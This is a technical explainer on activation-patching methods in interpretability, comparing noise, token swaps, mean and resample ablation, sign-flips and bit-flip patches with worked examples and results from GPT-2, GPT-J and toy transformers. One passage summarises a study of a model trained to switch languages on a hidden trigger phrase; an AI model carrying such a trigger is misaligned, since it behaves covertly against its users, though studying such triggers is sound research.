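The factual recall test in GPT-2 XL used 145 pairs of prompts with equal token counts and different answers. Each patched run restored five neighbouring MLP layers together at the last token of the subject. With noise, the effect of restoring the layers peaked clearly around layer 16, but this peak hardly stood out with token replacement. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with token replacement.

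Restoring several layers together also contributed to the peak. When Zhang and Nanda restored one MLP layer at a time, they found a weak peak or none under either corruption. With noise as the corruption and probability as the measure, restoring 3, 5 or 10 layers together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the corresponding single-layer effects. A sharp peak in the middle layers therefore shows what a block of layers can restore together under noise. It is weaker evidence that any one of those layers stores the fact.

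Zhang and Nanda cautioned that noise does not always give sharper peaks, and they did not conclude that the noise results were illusory or inflated. They also gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, short arithmetic problems and corrupted the two numbers, either with noise or by substituting random integers. For addition and subtraction, the effects were up to four times more concentrated with substitution than with noise, while for multiplication the two methods gave nearly the same results.

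Their IOI experiment used GPT-2 small and 500 prompts. They corrupted only the second mention of the repeated name. In the token swap, "John gave a book to" became "Mary gave a book to", which changes the answer from "Mary" to "John". They then restored each head's output at all positions and counted a head as detected if its effect lay at least two standard deviations from the average over heads. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already sorted the heads involved into classes, which gave a list to compare with. With the margin as the measure, the detections were:

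| Class of head | What it does | Token swap | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | Signals that a name has appeared before | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Induction | Signals the repetition by a longer route, through an earlier head | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| S-inhibition | Steers the name movers away from the repeated name | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Name mover | Copies the name it attends to into the output | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
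| Negative name mover | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The results from the two corruptions differ by one head here. They differ more when probability is the measure. Patching with noise then found none of the name movers and two S-inhibition heads, while patching with the swap found one name mover and three S-inhibition heads.

The contrast is clearer in the internal states. Head 0.10 (layer 0, head 10) is a duplicate token head, and Wang and colleagues found that it helps with the task. Under noise, its effect was negative, though less negative on the margin than on other measures. On clean prompts, this head attends from the second "John" to the first. Under noise, that pattern largely disappeared, which is unsurprising because the head reads the noisy embedding directly.

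On clean prompts, the name movers gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. After the token swap they kept the same pattern with the two names exchanged, but under noise they put 0.26 on the correct name and 0.21 on the other. Zhang and Nanda took this as tentative evidence that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing information. The split alone does not establish that, because a working mechanism that lacked information about which name was repeated might also attend to both. Restoring the S-inhibition heads gives stronger evidence, because it brought the normalised margin back to 1.04 after the swap but only to 0.49 under noise. Noise must therefore have affected the name movers, or something after them, by routes that the S-inhibition heads do not control.

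The choice of token to corrupt changed the results more than the choice between noise and a swap. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead of the second "John", both methods detected the same five heads by the margin, which were all three name movers and both negative name movers. The S-inhibition heads no longer appeared. Corrupting the second "John" mainly reveals how the model works out which name repeats, while corrupting the first two names reveals where it handles the names.

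Noise did worse on two other tasks. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", and the continuation should be above 45. Zhang and Nanda either added noise to "45" or replaced it with "01". When they measured effects by the margin, each method found five heads with positive effects, three of which were the same. Four of the five heads found by replacement matched earlier circuit studies. Noise also found three heads with negative effects that replacement did not. In a four-layer model that completes Python documentation, both methods highlighted the two heads that move the answer into place, but noise added many other detections when the measure was the margin. Based on this evidence, Zhang and Nanda recommended using matched tokens wherever a suitable replacement exists.

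### A comparison from 2026

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained to switch from English to French when its input contains a nine-token Latin trigger phrase. They corrupted the phrase in two ways. One replaced its embeddings with pure noise, which leaves no trace of the original, unlike the added noise in causal tracing. The other replaced them with the embeddings of common English words such as "the" and "of". With noise, the model wrote repeated characters, fragments of code or other degenerate text in 6 of the 10 outputs that they inspected.

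They then restored the clean residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time, on 30 prompts with five random draws each, and measured what share of the preference for French returned. At layers 7, 15 and 31, recovery under the two corruptions differed by no more than about 3 percentage points. At layer 3, recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with common words.

Kulumba and colleagues attribute the gap to what the later heads read. Heads in layers 4 to 7 gather information from the trigger's positions, and noise there disturbs the signal that the researcher has restored. By layer 7 the last position already contains what the model needs, so the state of the other positions hardly matters. In their discussion, they describe noise as inflating recovery at early layers, but their own figures show the opposite at layer 3.

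The noising experiment started from an intact trigger and inserted corrupted activations at the last position. Activations from common words removed about 95% of the preference for French. Activations from noise removed more than 100%, pushing the model further from French than corrupting the whole phrase did. Both results support the conclusion that the signal passes through this position, but only the common words gave a believable estimate of how much.

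### Averaging activations or averaging effects

Resample ablation often takes its values from arbitrary other prompts instead of matched ones. It inserts one activation per run and averages the effects over many runs, whereas mean ablation averages many activations first and inserts the result once.

Suppose a component outputs +1 or −1 equally often and the next step squares what it receives.

| | Component's output | After squaring |
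|---|---|---|
| Intact model | +1 or −1 | 1 |
| Mean ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Resample ablation | +1 or −1 | 1 |

Mean ablation changes the result from 1 to 0, while resampling leaves it at 1. If a is the component's output and f is the computation that follows, mean ablation gives f(average of a), and resampling gives the average of f(a). When f is squaring, the two differ by the variance of a, which is 1 here.

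Resampling correctly shows whether it matters which of its two values, 1 or −1, the component outputs. Mean ablation has an effect only because it inserts 0, a value the component never outputs. But removing the component would also change the result to 0. Resampling cannot detect that the next step needs an input of size 1, because every value it inserts has that size.

When the following computation is linear in the component's output, mean ablation and resampling have the same average effect but different effects on individual runs. Let a second component output b, also +1 or −1, and let the next step compute a × b, as in a parity task. Suppose the correct answer has a margin of 1 before the intervention. Mean ablation replaces a with 0, so the margin is 0 and the signed effect is 1 on every input. Under resampling, half the draws match the original value and have no effect. The other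 half reverse the answer, so the margin is −1 and the effect is 2. The average effect is again 1.

Even here, the two methods differ on a nonlinear measure. The average KL divergence from the intact predictions is 0.11 after mean ablation and 0.23 after resampling, because a confidently wrong answer raises KL divergence more than an undecided one. Li and Janson's IOI results also show a larger loss gap for resampling than for mean ablation in a typical component.

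Resampling also needs enough draws. In the parity example, the effect of one draw has a standard deviation of 1, so an average over 15 draws has a standard error of about 0.26. McGrath and colleagues used activations from 15 other prompts for each ablation in their 7-billion-parameter model. The ablated layer's average direct contribution fell to about zero, as it should, but individual replacements varied substantially. With a synthetic task on eight bits, a researcher can avoid sampling error by inserting the value from each of the 256 inputs.

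Some methods called resampling insert an average activation instead of one from a single input. *Explaining the Explainer* (van Breda and Acar, 2026) compares three replacements in a transformer that reads numerical data and writes a formula to fit them. Its "mean patching" inserts the average activation over 1,000 equations from training. Its "resample patching" replaces one operator, such as sine, with each of several unrelated operators and inserts the average activation over those versions. This is therefore a mean ablation with a narrower reference set, and in the squaring example it could also insert a 0. Only the third method inserts an activation from a single input, in which a closely related operator, such as cosine, replaces sine.

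Van Breda and Acar replaced every component in the encoder, the part of the model that reads the data, and checked whether the model still proposed sine. The intact model ranked sine among its top three choices every time. This fell to 0% when they used the mean over training equations, 24% with the mean over unrelated operators and 70% with cosine, though under the cosine swap the model never ranked sine first. Sine probably stayed in the top three so often because data from a sine and data from a cosine have much in common, and a matched swap leaves whatever they share in place. Van Breda and Acar recommend the mean over training equations because it more often led them to correct circuits, gave smaller ones and took less computation. They warn against single matched tokens unless a researcher has checked that the swap disrupts the behaviour.

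## What does a bit-flip patch measure?

A bit-flip patch is the smallest possible matched swap, because the two binary inputs differ in only one bit, as 1011 and 1111 do. The inserted value therefore differs from the original only to the extent that the component's output depends on that bit.

Researchers do not use the word "flip" consistently. At least three different operations have similar names:

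- Reversing an input bit and patching in the activation that results. This is the bit-flip patch.
- Reversing an activation directly, without a second input. A sign-flip multiplies the activation by minus one, and a reflection about the mean moves it to the same distance on the other side of its average.
- A hardware fault that changes a bit in the memory where a computer stores a model's weights. The fault affects every input until someone reloads the weights, and it has nothing to do with patching. The names are easy to confuse because a fault in the bit that stores a weight's sign also multiplies that weight by minus one.

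Some papers also use "flip" to mean a change in the model's prediction. The flip rate in *Sparsity Moves Computation* is the share of patches after which the model predicts a different token.

### Reversing an activation

Suppose the margin depends linearly on a component's output a:

margin = c + w·a

Here w·a is the component's contribution to the margin and c is everything else. Zero-ablation leaves a margin of c, so its signed effect is w·a. A sign-flip leaves c − w·a, so its signed effect is 2w·a. With a linear readout, a sign-flip therefore has twice the effect of zero-ablation on every input. It ranks the components in the same order and gives each effect the same sign, so it adds no information.

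Reflection about the mean likewise has twice the effect of mean ablation. If the output is μ + δ(x), where μ is its average and δ(x) is the part that varies with the input, reflection changes it to μ − δ(x). The effect is 2w·δ(x), compared with w·δ(x) for mean ablation.

These ratios do not hold when the later computation is nonlinear. If a component outputs +1 or −1 and the next step squares it, zero-ablation changes the result from 1 to 0, but a sign-flip leaves it at 1. If the component outputs 2 and the next step is a ReLU, both edits change the result from 2 to 0.

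A sign-flip does have one practical advantage over zero-ablation, because it can leave the scale of the residual stream unchanged. In the earlier example, where the stream was (3, 4), zero-ablating the 3 made RMSNorm enlarge the other entry. Flipping the sign of the 3 gives (−3, 4), which has the same root mean square as (3, 4). The scale stays the same whenever the component's output is perpendicular to the rest of the stream.

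The reversed value may be one that the component never produces. Consider again the component that outputs 3 when its input bit is 1 and 1 when the bit is 0. Starting from an output of 3, the operators insert these values:

| Operator | Inserted value |
|---|---|
| Zero-ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | 2 |
| Sign-flip | −3 |
| Reflection about the mean | 1 |
| Bit-flip patch | 1 |

Flipping the component's sign gives a value further from its natural values than zero-ablation does. Reflecting the component about its mean gives the value it naturally takes when the bit is flipped, but only because this component depends on nothing except that bit.

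### What changes when one input bit flips

To see what a flip isolates in a component that depends on several bits, write each bit as +1 or −1. Any function of such bits is a sum of products of them, with one coefficient for each possible product. For two bits,

a(x) = c₀ + c₁·s₁ + c₂·s₂ + c₁₂·s₁·s₂

The coefficients are numbers if a is the component's contribution to the margin, and vectors if it is the component's whole output. What each operator changes then follows by derivation, without any experiment:

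- Zero-ablation removes every term.
- Mean ablation removes every term except the constant c₀. Over all possible inputs, each product of bits is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so it averages zero.
- Flipping bit i reverses the sign of every term that contains sᵢ and leaves the other terms alone.

A term that changes sign changes by twice its value. Therefore,

a(x) − a(x with bit i flipped) = 2 × (sum of the terms that contain sᵢ)

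As an example, let a component's contribution to the margin be

a = 1 + 2s₁ + 0.5s₁s₂

and let the input be s₁ = s₂ = +1, so that a is 3.5. The model also reads a third bit, which this component ignores.

| Operator | Contribution afterwards | Signed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablation | 0 | 3.5 |
| Mean ablation | 1 | 2.5 |
| Flip of bit 1 | −1.5 | 5 |
| Flip of bit 2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Flip of bit 3 | 3.5 | 0 |
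| Sign-flip | −3.5 | 7 |
| Reflection about the mean | −1.5 | 5 |

The sum of the halved bit-flip effects can differ from the component's total response to its input, because it counts a product of k bits k times. Here the three halved effects add up to 2.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 3, but the part of the output that varies with the input is only 2.5. The extra 0.5 comes from the interaction term 0.5s₁s₂, which is counted once for each of its two bits. For a component that outputs the parity of eight bits as +1 or −1, half the sum of the eight flip effects is 8 in size, while mean ablation has an effect of 1.

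Comparing a joint flip of both bits with the separate flips isolates the interaction. In the example, the joint flip changes the contribution to 1 − 2 + 0.5 = −0.5, an effect of 4, while the separate flips have effects of 5 and 1, which add up to 6. The product s₁s₂ changes sign in each separate flip but not in the joint one. Each sign change contributes twice the interaction term, so the difference of 2 is four times that term.

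A sign-flip reverses every term in the expansion, so it matches a flip of bit 1 on all inputs if and only if every term contains s₁. The component must therefore have zero mean, since a constant term doesn't contain s₁. Reflection about the mean leaves the constant unchanged, so only the non-constant terms need to contain s₁. Both do in the example, so reflection matches the flip of bit 1. If the component also wrote 0.3s₃, they would differ, because reflection would reverse that term and flipping bit 1 would not.

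This derivation assumes that all combinations of bits are equally common and that the margin is linear in the component's output. If bits 1 and 2 always agree in the data, s₁s₂ is always +1, the mean in the example is 1.5 instead of 1, and flipping one bit alone produces an input that never occurs. The formula for a(x) holds even if the margin is not linear, but later layers may respond nonlinearly to the change, or other components that still carry the old value of the bit may offset the change.

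### The influence of a bit

The mathematical analysis of Boolean functions uses the same differences. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) define the absolute influence of a bit at a given input as the length of the change in a function's output when that bit flips. They apply this definition to whole transformers to prove that transformers cannot learn certain functions. For the component above, the three influences at s₁ = s₂ = +1 are 5, 1 and 0. A bit-flip patch measures how much of a bit's influence on the margin passes through one component.

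Influence has no sign because the signed effect of flipping a bit averages to zero over all inputs, for every function and every bit. Inputs come in pairs that differ only in the flipped bit, and the flip changes the output by opposite amounts for the two inputs in a pair. In the example, flipping bit 2 changes the output by −1 when the two bits agree and by +1 when they differ.

Signed effects on the margin do not always cancel in this way. If flipping the bit also changes the correct answer, the logits are subtracted in opposite orders for the two inputs in a pair, so the two effects have the same sign. If the correct answer stays the same, the two effects cancel under a linear readout. A researcher can then average the squared changes instead, which gives 17 for bit 1 and 1 for bit 2. Each average is four times the sum of the squared coefficients of the terms that contain that bit.

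Whether flipping one bit changes the right answer depends on the task. Kövér and colleagues define sensitivity as the sum of squared changes in the output over all single-bit flips. When the output is only 0 or 1, this is the number of flips that change it. Every input to an eight-bit parity task has a sensitivity of 8. For the eight-bit majority task, which asks whether there are more 1s than 0s, their formulas give a sensitivity of 0 for 130 of the 256 inputs. On one of these inputs, such as 11111110, no single flip changes the right answer. The margin between the two answers then cannot have opposite signs on the clean and corrupted inputs, so a researcher has to flip several bits or choose more balanced inputs.

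Parity is the most convenient task for bit-flip patches, but it is hard for transformers to learn. Kövér and colleagues prove that, for long enough inputs, a randomly initialised transformer almost never computes a function that, like parity, has no low-sensitivity inputs. This doesn't rule out training a small model on eight-bit parity.

### Following a flipped bit through a memory lookup

*Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow* (June 2026), a post on a personal blog, traces a flipped bit through a toy transformer. The model reads a memory of one-bit cells and has to output the bit at a given address.

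A memory with two cells shows what the flips should do. Let t = +1 point to cell 1 and t = −1 to cell 2. The correct output is

0.5s₁ + 0.5s₂ + 0.5t·s₁ − 0.5t·s₂

When t is +1, the two terms with s₁ add up to s₁, and the two with s₂ cancel. Flipping cell 1 therefore reverses the output, and flipping cell 2 changes nothing. Flipping cell 2 does reverse the output when t is −1, so a zero effect on one input does not mean that the function ignores the bit. Flipping the address t changes the output only when the two cells hold different values.

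The trained model came close to this ideal behaviour. Flipping the addressed cell changed its output to the new value about 99.5% of the time, and flipping any other cell changed it about 0.5% of the time. This test shows that the model reads the right cell, but not how it does so, because the test does not involve internal activations.

With a small memory, the attention weights showed the lookup directly. One layer gathered the address and the next attended strongly to the addressed cell. With a larger memory, the final query barely concentrated on the correct cell for most addresses. The patching experiment compared a clean run with a run that had the addressed bit flipped. It used denoising, which here meant copying clean residual-stream vectors into the flipped run one layer and position at a time. The positions that restored the answer formed a path from the addressed cell to the output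 position. The attention weights did not show this path, because a head can attend strongly to a position while copying little from it, or copy important information with a small weight.

The post gives the direction of this path but no effect sizes, so it is useful mainly as an illustration of the method. The experiment also traces only the stored value, not how the model selects the cell. Both runs have the same address, so restoring an activation that depends only on the address has no effect. To study the selection, a researcher would flip an address bit, using memories in which the old and new cells hold different values.

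### Flipping a carry in addition

In an addition task, the variable that changes between two runs can be whether a carry arrives at a digit, rather than a token in the input. *Sparsity Moves Computation* trained one-layer models to add 7 to a three-digit number, writing the ones digit first. The model has to add 7 at the ones position and, at each later position, 1 if a carry arrives and 0 if not. A carry reaches the tens position exactly when the ones digit is 3 or more. The experiments paired inputs that need different operations at the same output position, then exchanged either the attention output or the MLP output at that position.

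In the models with an ordinary MLP, the results at the tens position were:

| Measure | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the correct digit's logit | about 40%, over all positions | about 60% |
| Share of pairs whose prediction changed after the patch | about 0.5 | about 0.1 |

*Sparsity Moves Computation* explains that attention carries the information that distinguishes the competing digits, even though the MLP contributes more to the logit. Suppose the correct tens digit is 5 with a carry and 4 without one. If the MLP adds 6 to the logits of both digits and attention adds 4 to the correct digit's logit only, the MLP supplies 60% of the correct logit. Swapping the MLP's output between the inputs with and without a carry leaves the prediction unchanged, while swapping attention's output changes it to the other digit.

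The comparison between the two patches is slightly uneven because the MLP comes after attention in these models and its input includes attention's output. The flip rate for attention therefore includes any effect of the patch on the MLP, whereas patching the MLP changes only the MLP's own contribution. The higher rate for attention shows that the carry information passes through attention, but not that attention alone turns that information into a digit.

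The pattern also doesn't hold at every position. At the hundreds position, patching the MLP changed the prediction more often than patching attention did in three of the four architectures, including the one with an ordinary MLP.

Zero-ablation, by contrast, shows that the model needs both components to write correct digits. Averaged over the four output digits, accuracy fell from 100% to 11.9% without the MLP and to 32.3% without attention. The 32.3% overstates how well the model does without attention, because the fourth digit is 0 for 993 of the 1,000 inputs, and always writing 0 there would give about 25% on its own. The bit-flip patch tests more narrowly which component's output has to change when the carry changes.

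A flip rate also counts every change in the predicted digit, whether the patch produces the donor's answer, as a successful transfer of the carry should, or some third digit.

### Changing one factor at a time

Darade and Thorat (2026) made that distinction in *Represented Is Not Computed*. They trained three 10-layer transformers to extract one digit of a number written in another base. The prompt gives a number N between 0 and 999, a base B between 2 and 30, and a digit position D. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the answer is 15, because 255 is 15 × 16 + 15. The models correctly answered 99.83% of questions on combinations of N and B not seen in training.

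The formula for the answer is

(N ÷ B^D, rounded down) mod B

This suggests that the model might compute B^D first, then divide, round and take the remainder. Linear probes, which are regressions from activations to a chosen quantity, seemed to support this. From the residual stream at the position of D, a probe predicted B^D perfectly and N ÷ B^D with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. But some of these quantities were already easy to predict in untrained networks, so the probes do not establish that the model learned to compute and use them.

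Darade and Thorat tested what the positions that write the answer read from the position of D. For each question, they chose three donor questions, which differed from it in only N, only B or only D. Every donor had a different answer from the original question. N, B and D can each take many values, but the logic is the same as in a bit-flip patch. They replaced the keys and values at the position of D, which determine how strongly a head attends to that position and what it copies from it, with the donor's. They did this at every layer, but only for attention from the answer positions, and left the residual stream at D unchanged.

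| Only difference in the donor | Original answer | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

If the answer positions had relied on N ÷ B^D from this route, changing N or B would have affected the answers too. In the expansion, any interaction between D and N contains N, so a donor that differs in N would reveal it. The zeros in the table therefore rule out such interactions as well as a direct contribution from N. A separate 5-layer model showed the same pattern, giving the donor's answer 99.87% of the time when D differed.

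Blocking the route altogether was less informative, because it shows that accuracy depends on the route but not what information the route carries. Accuracy fell to 32.06% when the answer positions could not attend to the position of D at any layer, and to 73.08% when only the first two layers were blocked. Patching a D donor into the second layer alone changed 67.63% of answers to the donor's and left 25.11% unchanged, so most but not all of the transfer happens there. In this test, the share of donor answers ranged from 42.72% to 81.13% across the three networks.

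The result concerns one route and one measure. The logits can shift without changing the answer, so N and B may still have small effects on the margin. The model might also compute the quotient elsewhere, for example at the answer positions. Darade and Thorat did not break down the computation there, but they searched for a smaller set of attention routes that could support the task. They found mostly separate routes for N, B and D that meet at the answer positions. With only these routes, the models still answered 93.40% of questions correctly.

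### Parity as an internal variable

A binary variable can also be a property of a whole sequence. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied models that read a series of reorderings of three or five objects and report the final order. Each reordering, or permutation, can be made by swapping pairs of objects, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is even or odd. The parity of the final order is therefore the parity of the total number of swaps in the sequence. Most of the experiments used Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters, fine-tuned on sequences of 100 permutations.

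Each clean sequence is paired with a corrupted one, made by changing the first permutation. The corrupted sequence is then run with the clean residual stream restored at one layer, at all positions up to some point t. If this brings back the clean answer, the information from the first permutation is still somewhere in the restored positions. If it has no effect, later positions already hold the information needed for the answer.

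Each model had learned one of two procedures, and models that differed only in the order of their training data could learn different ones. In the associative procedure, each layer combines neighbouring stretches of the sequence, so the length covered roughly doubles with each layer. In the parity-associative procedure, early layers compute the parity of the whole sequence at once, and the associative procedure supplies the rest of the answer.

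To tell the two apart, Li and colleagues sorted the pairs of sequences by whether the clean and corrupted final orders have the same parity.

| Procedure | Same parity | Opposite parity |
|---|---|---|
| Associative | The stretch that must be restored grows exponentially with depth | The same pattern |
| Parity-associative | The same exponential pattern | The model fixes the parity at about layers 3 to 5, for all positions at once |

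In a same-parity pair, an activation that encodes only parity is identical in both runs, so patching it has no effect, and the patch measures only how the model computes the rest of the final order. With opposite-parity pairs in a parity-associative model, restoring a stretch of activations after the early layers moved the logits towards the clean answer but left the parity wrong. The patch had restored some information about the final order, but the model was still using the corrupted parity.

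Averaging the two kinds of pairs would hide this. A parity-associative model would show a region of roughly half recovery, and a reader could not tell whether the patch produced half recovery on every pair or full recovery on some and none on others.

The final orders in an opposite-parity pair can differ in more than parity. Three objects have six possible orders. Li and colleagues found that activations in the parity-associative models group these orders into three clusters, each with one even and one odd order. A pure parity flip would exchange the two orders in one cluster. Pairs chosen by parity alone can also come from different clusters, in which case both parity and cluster change.

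Li and colleagues also replaced activations with zeros. This showed which positions mattered at each layer. The important positions were further apart in deeper layers, as expected from a doubling procedure. Zeroing an activation removes the parity along with everything else in it, so this experiment could not distinguish the two procedures the way the sorted pairs did.

### Sign-flips in larger models

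*The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) is the most direct recent test of sign-flips, though its four language models, at 4 to 32 billion parameters, are much larger than the small transformers covered here. The paper examines whether each individual entry, or dimension, of the residual stream is positive or negative. A concept such as "animals" corresponds to a set of dimensions whose signs are consistent across words for that concept and differ from those of the general vocabulary.

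Each bit-flip patch reversed the signs of a concept's dimensions during a run. The resulting change in the logits of the concept's words was compared with three controls, using five concepts in each model.

| Model | Concept's signs reversed | Each of the three controls |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | −10 to −14 | about 0 |
| Gemma 3-4B | −19 to −24 | about 0 |
| Mistral 7B | −5 to −7 | about 0 |
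| Qwen3-32B | −5 to −9 | about 0 |

One control reversed the signs of a different concept's dimensions, leaving out any that the two concepts shared. Another reversed the signs of the same number of randomly chosen dimensions. Both are good evidence that the effect depends on which dimensions change. The random control would be stronger if it also matched the size of the entries. Reversing the sign of an entry h changes it by 2|h|, so reversing a few large entries can change the activation more than reversing many small ones.

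The remaining control forced the concept's dimensions to take the signs the concept predicts. Nalagatla and colleagues present this control as evidence that the sign matters and the magnitude does not. But they note that the dimensions usually have the predicted signs already, so the control changes little and should have little effect under any explanation.

The effect appeared only when more than about 200 to 500 of the 2,560 to 5,120 dimensions in these models were reversed, so no single dimension works as a switch for a concept. The threshold also does not fit a simple linear readout, in which the effect would on average grow in proportion to the number of reversed dimensions.

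These edits flip signs about zero, so they can greatly change an activation that is close to its mean if that mean is far from zero. In a dimension that averages 5, flipping the sign of 5.5 changes it by 11, whereas reflecting it about the mean changes it by 1. Nalagatla and colleagues avoided a similar problem when they searched for concepts without labelled words. They measured signs relative to each dimension's average, because dimensions that are almost always positive would otherwise have dominated the comparison. Most dimensions that distinguish a concept are not like this, so flipping about zero is probably less of a problem in their experiment than it would be for an arbitrary attention head.

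They also tried the reverse operation. After corrupting the token that names a prompt's subject, they restored only the signs of the clean state at one early layer and kept the corrupted magnitudes. Across eight models, this recovered a median of 94% to 100% of the answer's lost probability, while random signs lowered the probability further. Because the restored signs came from a run on the clean prompt, this is closer to patching between two inputs than to multiplying an activation by minus one.

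## What does the sign of an effect mean, and why can operators disagree about it?

A negative effect means only that the margin was lower with the original activation than with its replacement. A different replacement can therefore give a different sign, even for the same component on the same input. A negative effect is different from a reversed activation of the kind Nalagatla and colleagues produced.

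### Four heads that report one bit

Suppose a model reads a bit s, which is +1 or −1, and has to answer "+" or "−" to match. Its score is logit("+") − logit("−"), and four heads add to it:

- A = 2s
- B = −3 + s
- C = 3
- D = −0.5s

The four outputs add up to 2.5s. The margin is the score itself when "+" is correct and minus the score when "−" is correct, so it is 2.5 on both inputs. If both inputs are equally common, the heads' means are 0, −3, 3 and 0. The signed effects are then:

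| Operator | Input | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablation | s = +1 | 2 | −2 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Zero-ablation | s = −1 | 2 | 4 | −3 | −0.5 |
| Zero-ablation | average of both | 2 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Mean ablation | either | 2 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Bit-flip patch | either | 4 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

At s = +1, head B outputs −2 and looks harmful under zero-ablation but helpful under the other two operators. Replacing its output with 0 raises the margin from 2.5 to 4.5, whereas the mean of −3 lowers the margin to 1.5 and the flipped value of −4 lowers it to 0.5. All three results are correct. B's output favours "−" on every input, so deleting it helps whenever the answer is "+". But the output is less negative when the bit is +1, and that difference helps the model distinguish the two inputs.

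The same reasoning covers any head that outputs m + k·s, where m is a constant and k is its response to the bit:

| Operator | Signed effect |
|---|---|
| Zero-ablation | k + m·s |
| Mean ablation | k |
| Bit-flip patch | 2k |

Mean ablation and the bit-flip patch always agree in sign here, because both depend only on k. Zero-ablation agrees with them on both inputs if m is smaller in magnitude than k. If m is larger, as in head B, zero-ablation gives the opposite sign on one of the two inputs. Head D has no constant and responds to the bit in the wrong direction, so its effect is negative under every operator and input.

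As in the earlier one-bit example, zero-ablation and mean ablation agree on average only when the inputs are balanced, so that m·s cancels. If three quarters of the inputs have s = +1, B's average effect is 0.75 × (−2) + 0.25 × 4 = −0.5 under zero-ablation and 0.75 under mean ablation. B looks harmful on average under zero-ablation whenever more than two thirds of the inputs have s = +1.

Averages can also hide large effects. Head C has an average effect of 0 under zero-ablation, although removing it moves the margin up or down by 3. Taking absolute values before averaging avoids the cancellation but loses the sign. The averages for zero-ablation become 2, 3, 3 and 0.5, so C ties for first place despite carrying no information about the bit, and D appears to weakly support the right answer. Reporting the effects separately for each correct answer avoids both problems.

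The output measure matters as much as the operator. If a researcher averages the effect on the score for "+" instead of on the margin, the averages under zero-ablation are 0, −3, 3 and 0. The parts of the heads' outputs that depend on the bit cancel in these averages, leaving only the constants.

We can normalise the bit-flip effects by dividing them by 5, which is the clean margin of 2.5 minus the corrupted margin of −2.5. This gives 0.8, 0.4, 0 and −0.2, which sum to 1 because the score is a plain sum and the list includes every head. They are still not shares in the usual sense, since A and B together account for 1.2 and D subtracts 0.2.

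### Heads in GPT-2 small that suppress the correct name

Two heads in GPT-2 small resemble head D on the IOI task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found them with path patching, a narrower form of activation patching. They replaced each head's output with its value on a prompt with the same template but three unrelated names. Other heads still received the original output, so the change could reach the logits only directly or through MLP layers.

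Replacing any of the three name movers (heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) lowered the margin considerably, while replacing head 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. Wang and colleagues called the latter two negative name movers. They calculated from the weights what each head would write if it attended only to a name, then reversed the sign of the result. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens 98% of the time for the negative name movers, compared with 12% for an average head, so these two heads in effect lower the score of the name they attend to.

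Why would training produce a head that works against the right answer? Wang and colleagues speculated that such heads help the model hedge, since a confident mistake is costly in training. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, later studied what head 10.7 does on ordinary web text. They described a process with three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a word that already appears in the text, such as "love" after "All's fair in love and".
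2. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

In a sample from the 5% of predictions on which the head had the greatest effect, 80% fitted this description. Removing everything the head does except copy suppression preserved 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence.

The same mechanism can produce either sign. When "war" is the correct answer and "love" is the wrong one, head 10.7 lowers the logit of "love", which raises the margin, so its effect is positive. In IOI, earlier heads predict the correct name and 10.7 suppresses it, so its effect is negative. The effect is also negative on repeated sequences of random tokens, where copying gives the correct answer. On these sequences, 10.7 suppresses the correct token more than any other head in GPT-2 small.

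Over ordinary text, the head lowers the model's average loss. McDougall and colleagues also found that removing its direct effect changed the model from slightly overconfident to underconfident, which fits the idea of hedging. They caution that better calibration may be a side effect of suppressing naive copying. The term "negative head" describes the head's behaviour on tasks where copying is correct, but is a poor description of its role in the whole model.

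The negative effect that Zhang and Nanda found for head 0.10 under noise is different because its sign probably came from the corruption.

Negative heads also make it harder to tell whether a circuit is complete. In the four-head example, keeping A and B and setting the other heads to their means gives a margin of 3, or 120% of the full model's. Adding D makes the result more accurate but lowers the margin. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a circuit with only half of the positive components and none of the negative ones can appear to explain everything, and they call this an unsolved problem.

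In the IOI study, the full model has an average margin of 3.56. The 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed, which includes the negative name movers, differs from this by 0.46. A smaller circuit without the negative name movers or the backup heads differs by only 0.1, but this close match is misleading. When Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the smaller circuit and from the full model, the full model often kept a much higher margin.

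KL divergence is one proposed remedy, because it also penalises a circuit that is more confident than the model. But as Heimersheim and Nanda note, it is also affected by many changes in the output that are unrelated to the task.

### Why probability can miss a negative head

In a denoising experiment, the correct answer often starts with a low probability. Because a probability cannot fall below zero, a head that works against the correct answer can lower that probability only slightly.

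The four-head example shows how much this matters. Let the clean input be s = +1 and the corrupted input s = −1. In the corrupted run, the margin for "+" is −2.5 and its probability is 0.076. Restoring one head at a time gives:

| Restored head | Margin afterwards | Effect on margin | Probability afterwards | Effect on probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 4 | 0.818 | 0.742 |
| B | −0.5 | 2 | 0.378 | 0.302 |
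| C | −2.5 | 0 | 0.076 | 0 |
| D | −3.5 | −1 | 0.029 | −0.047 |

D's effect on the margin is half the size of B's, but its effect on the probability is less than a sixth the size of B's. Even a much stronger negative head could not lower the probability by more than 0.076.

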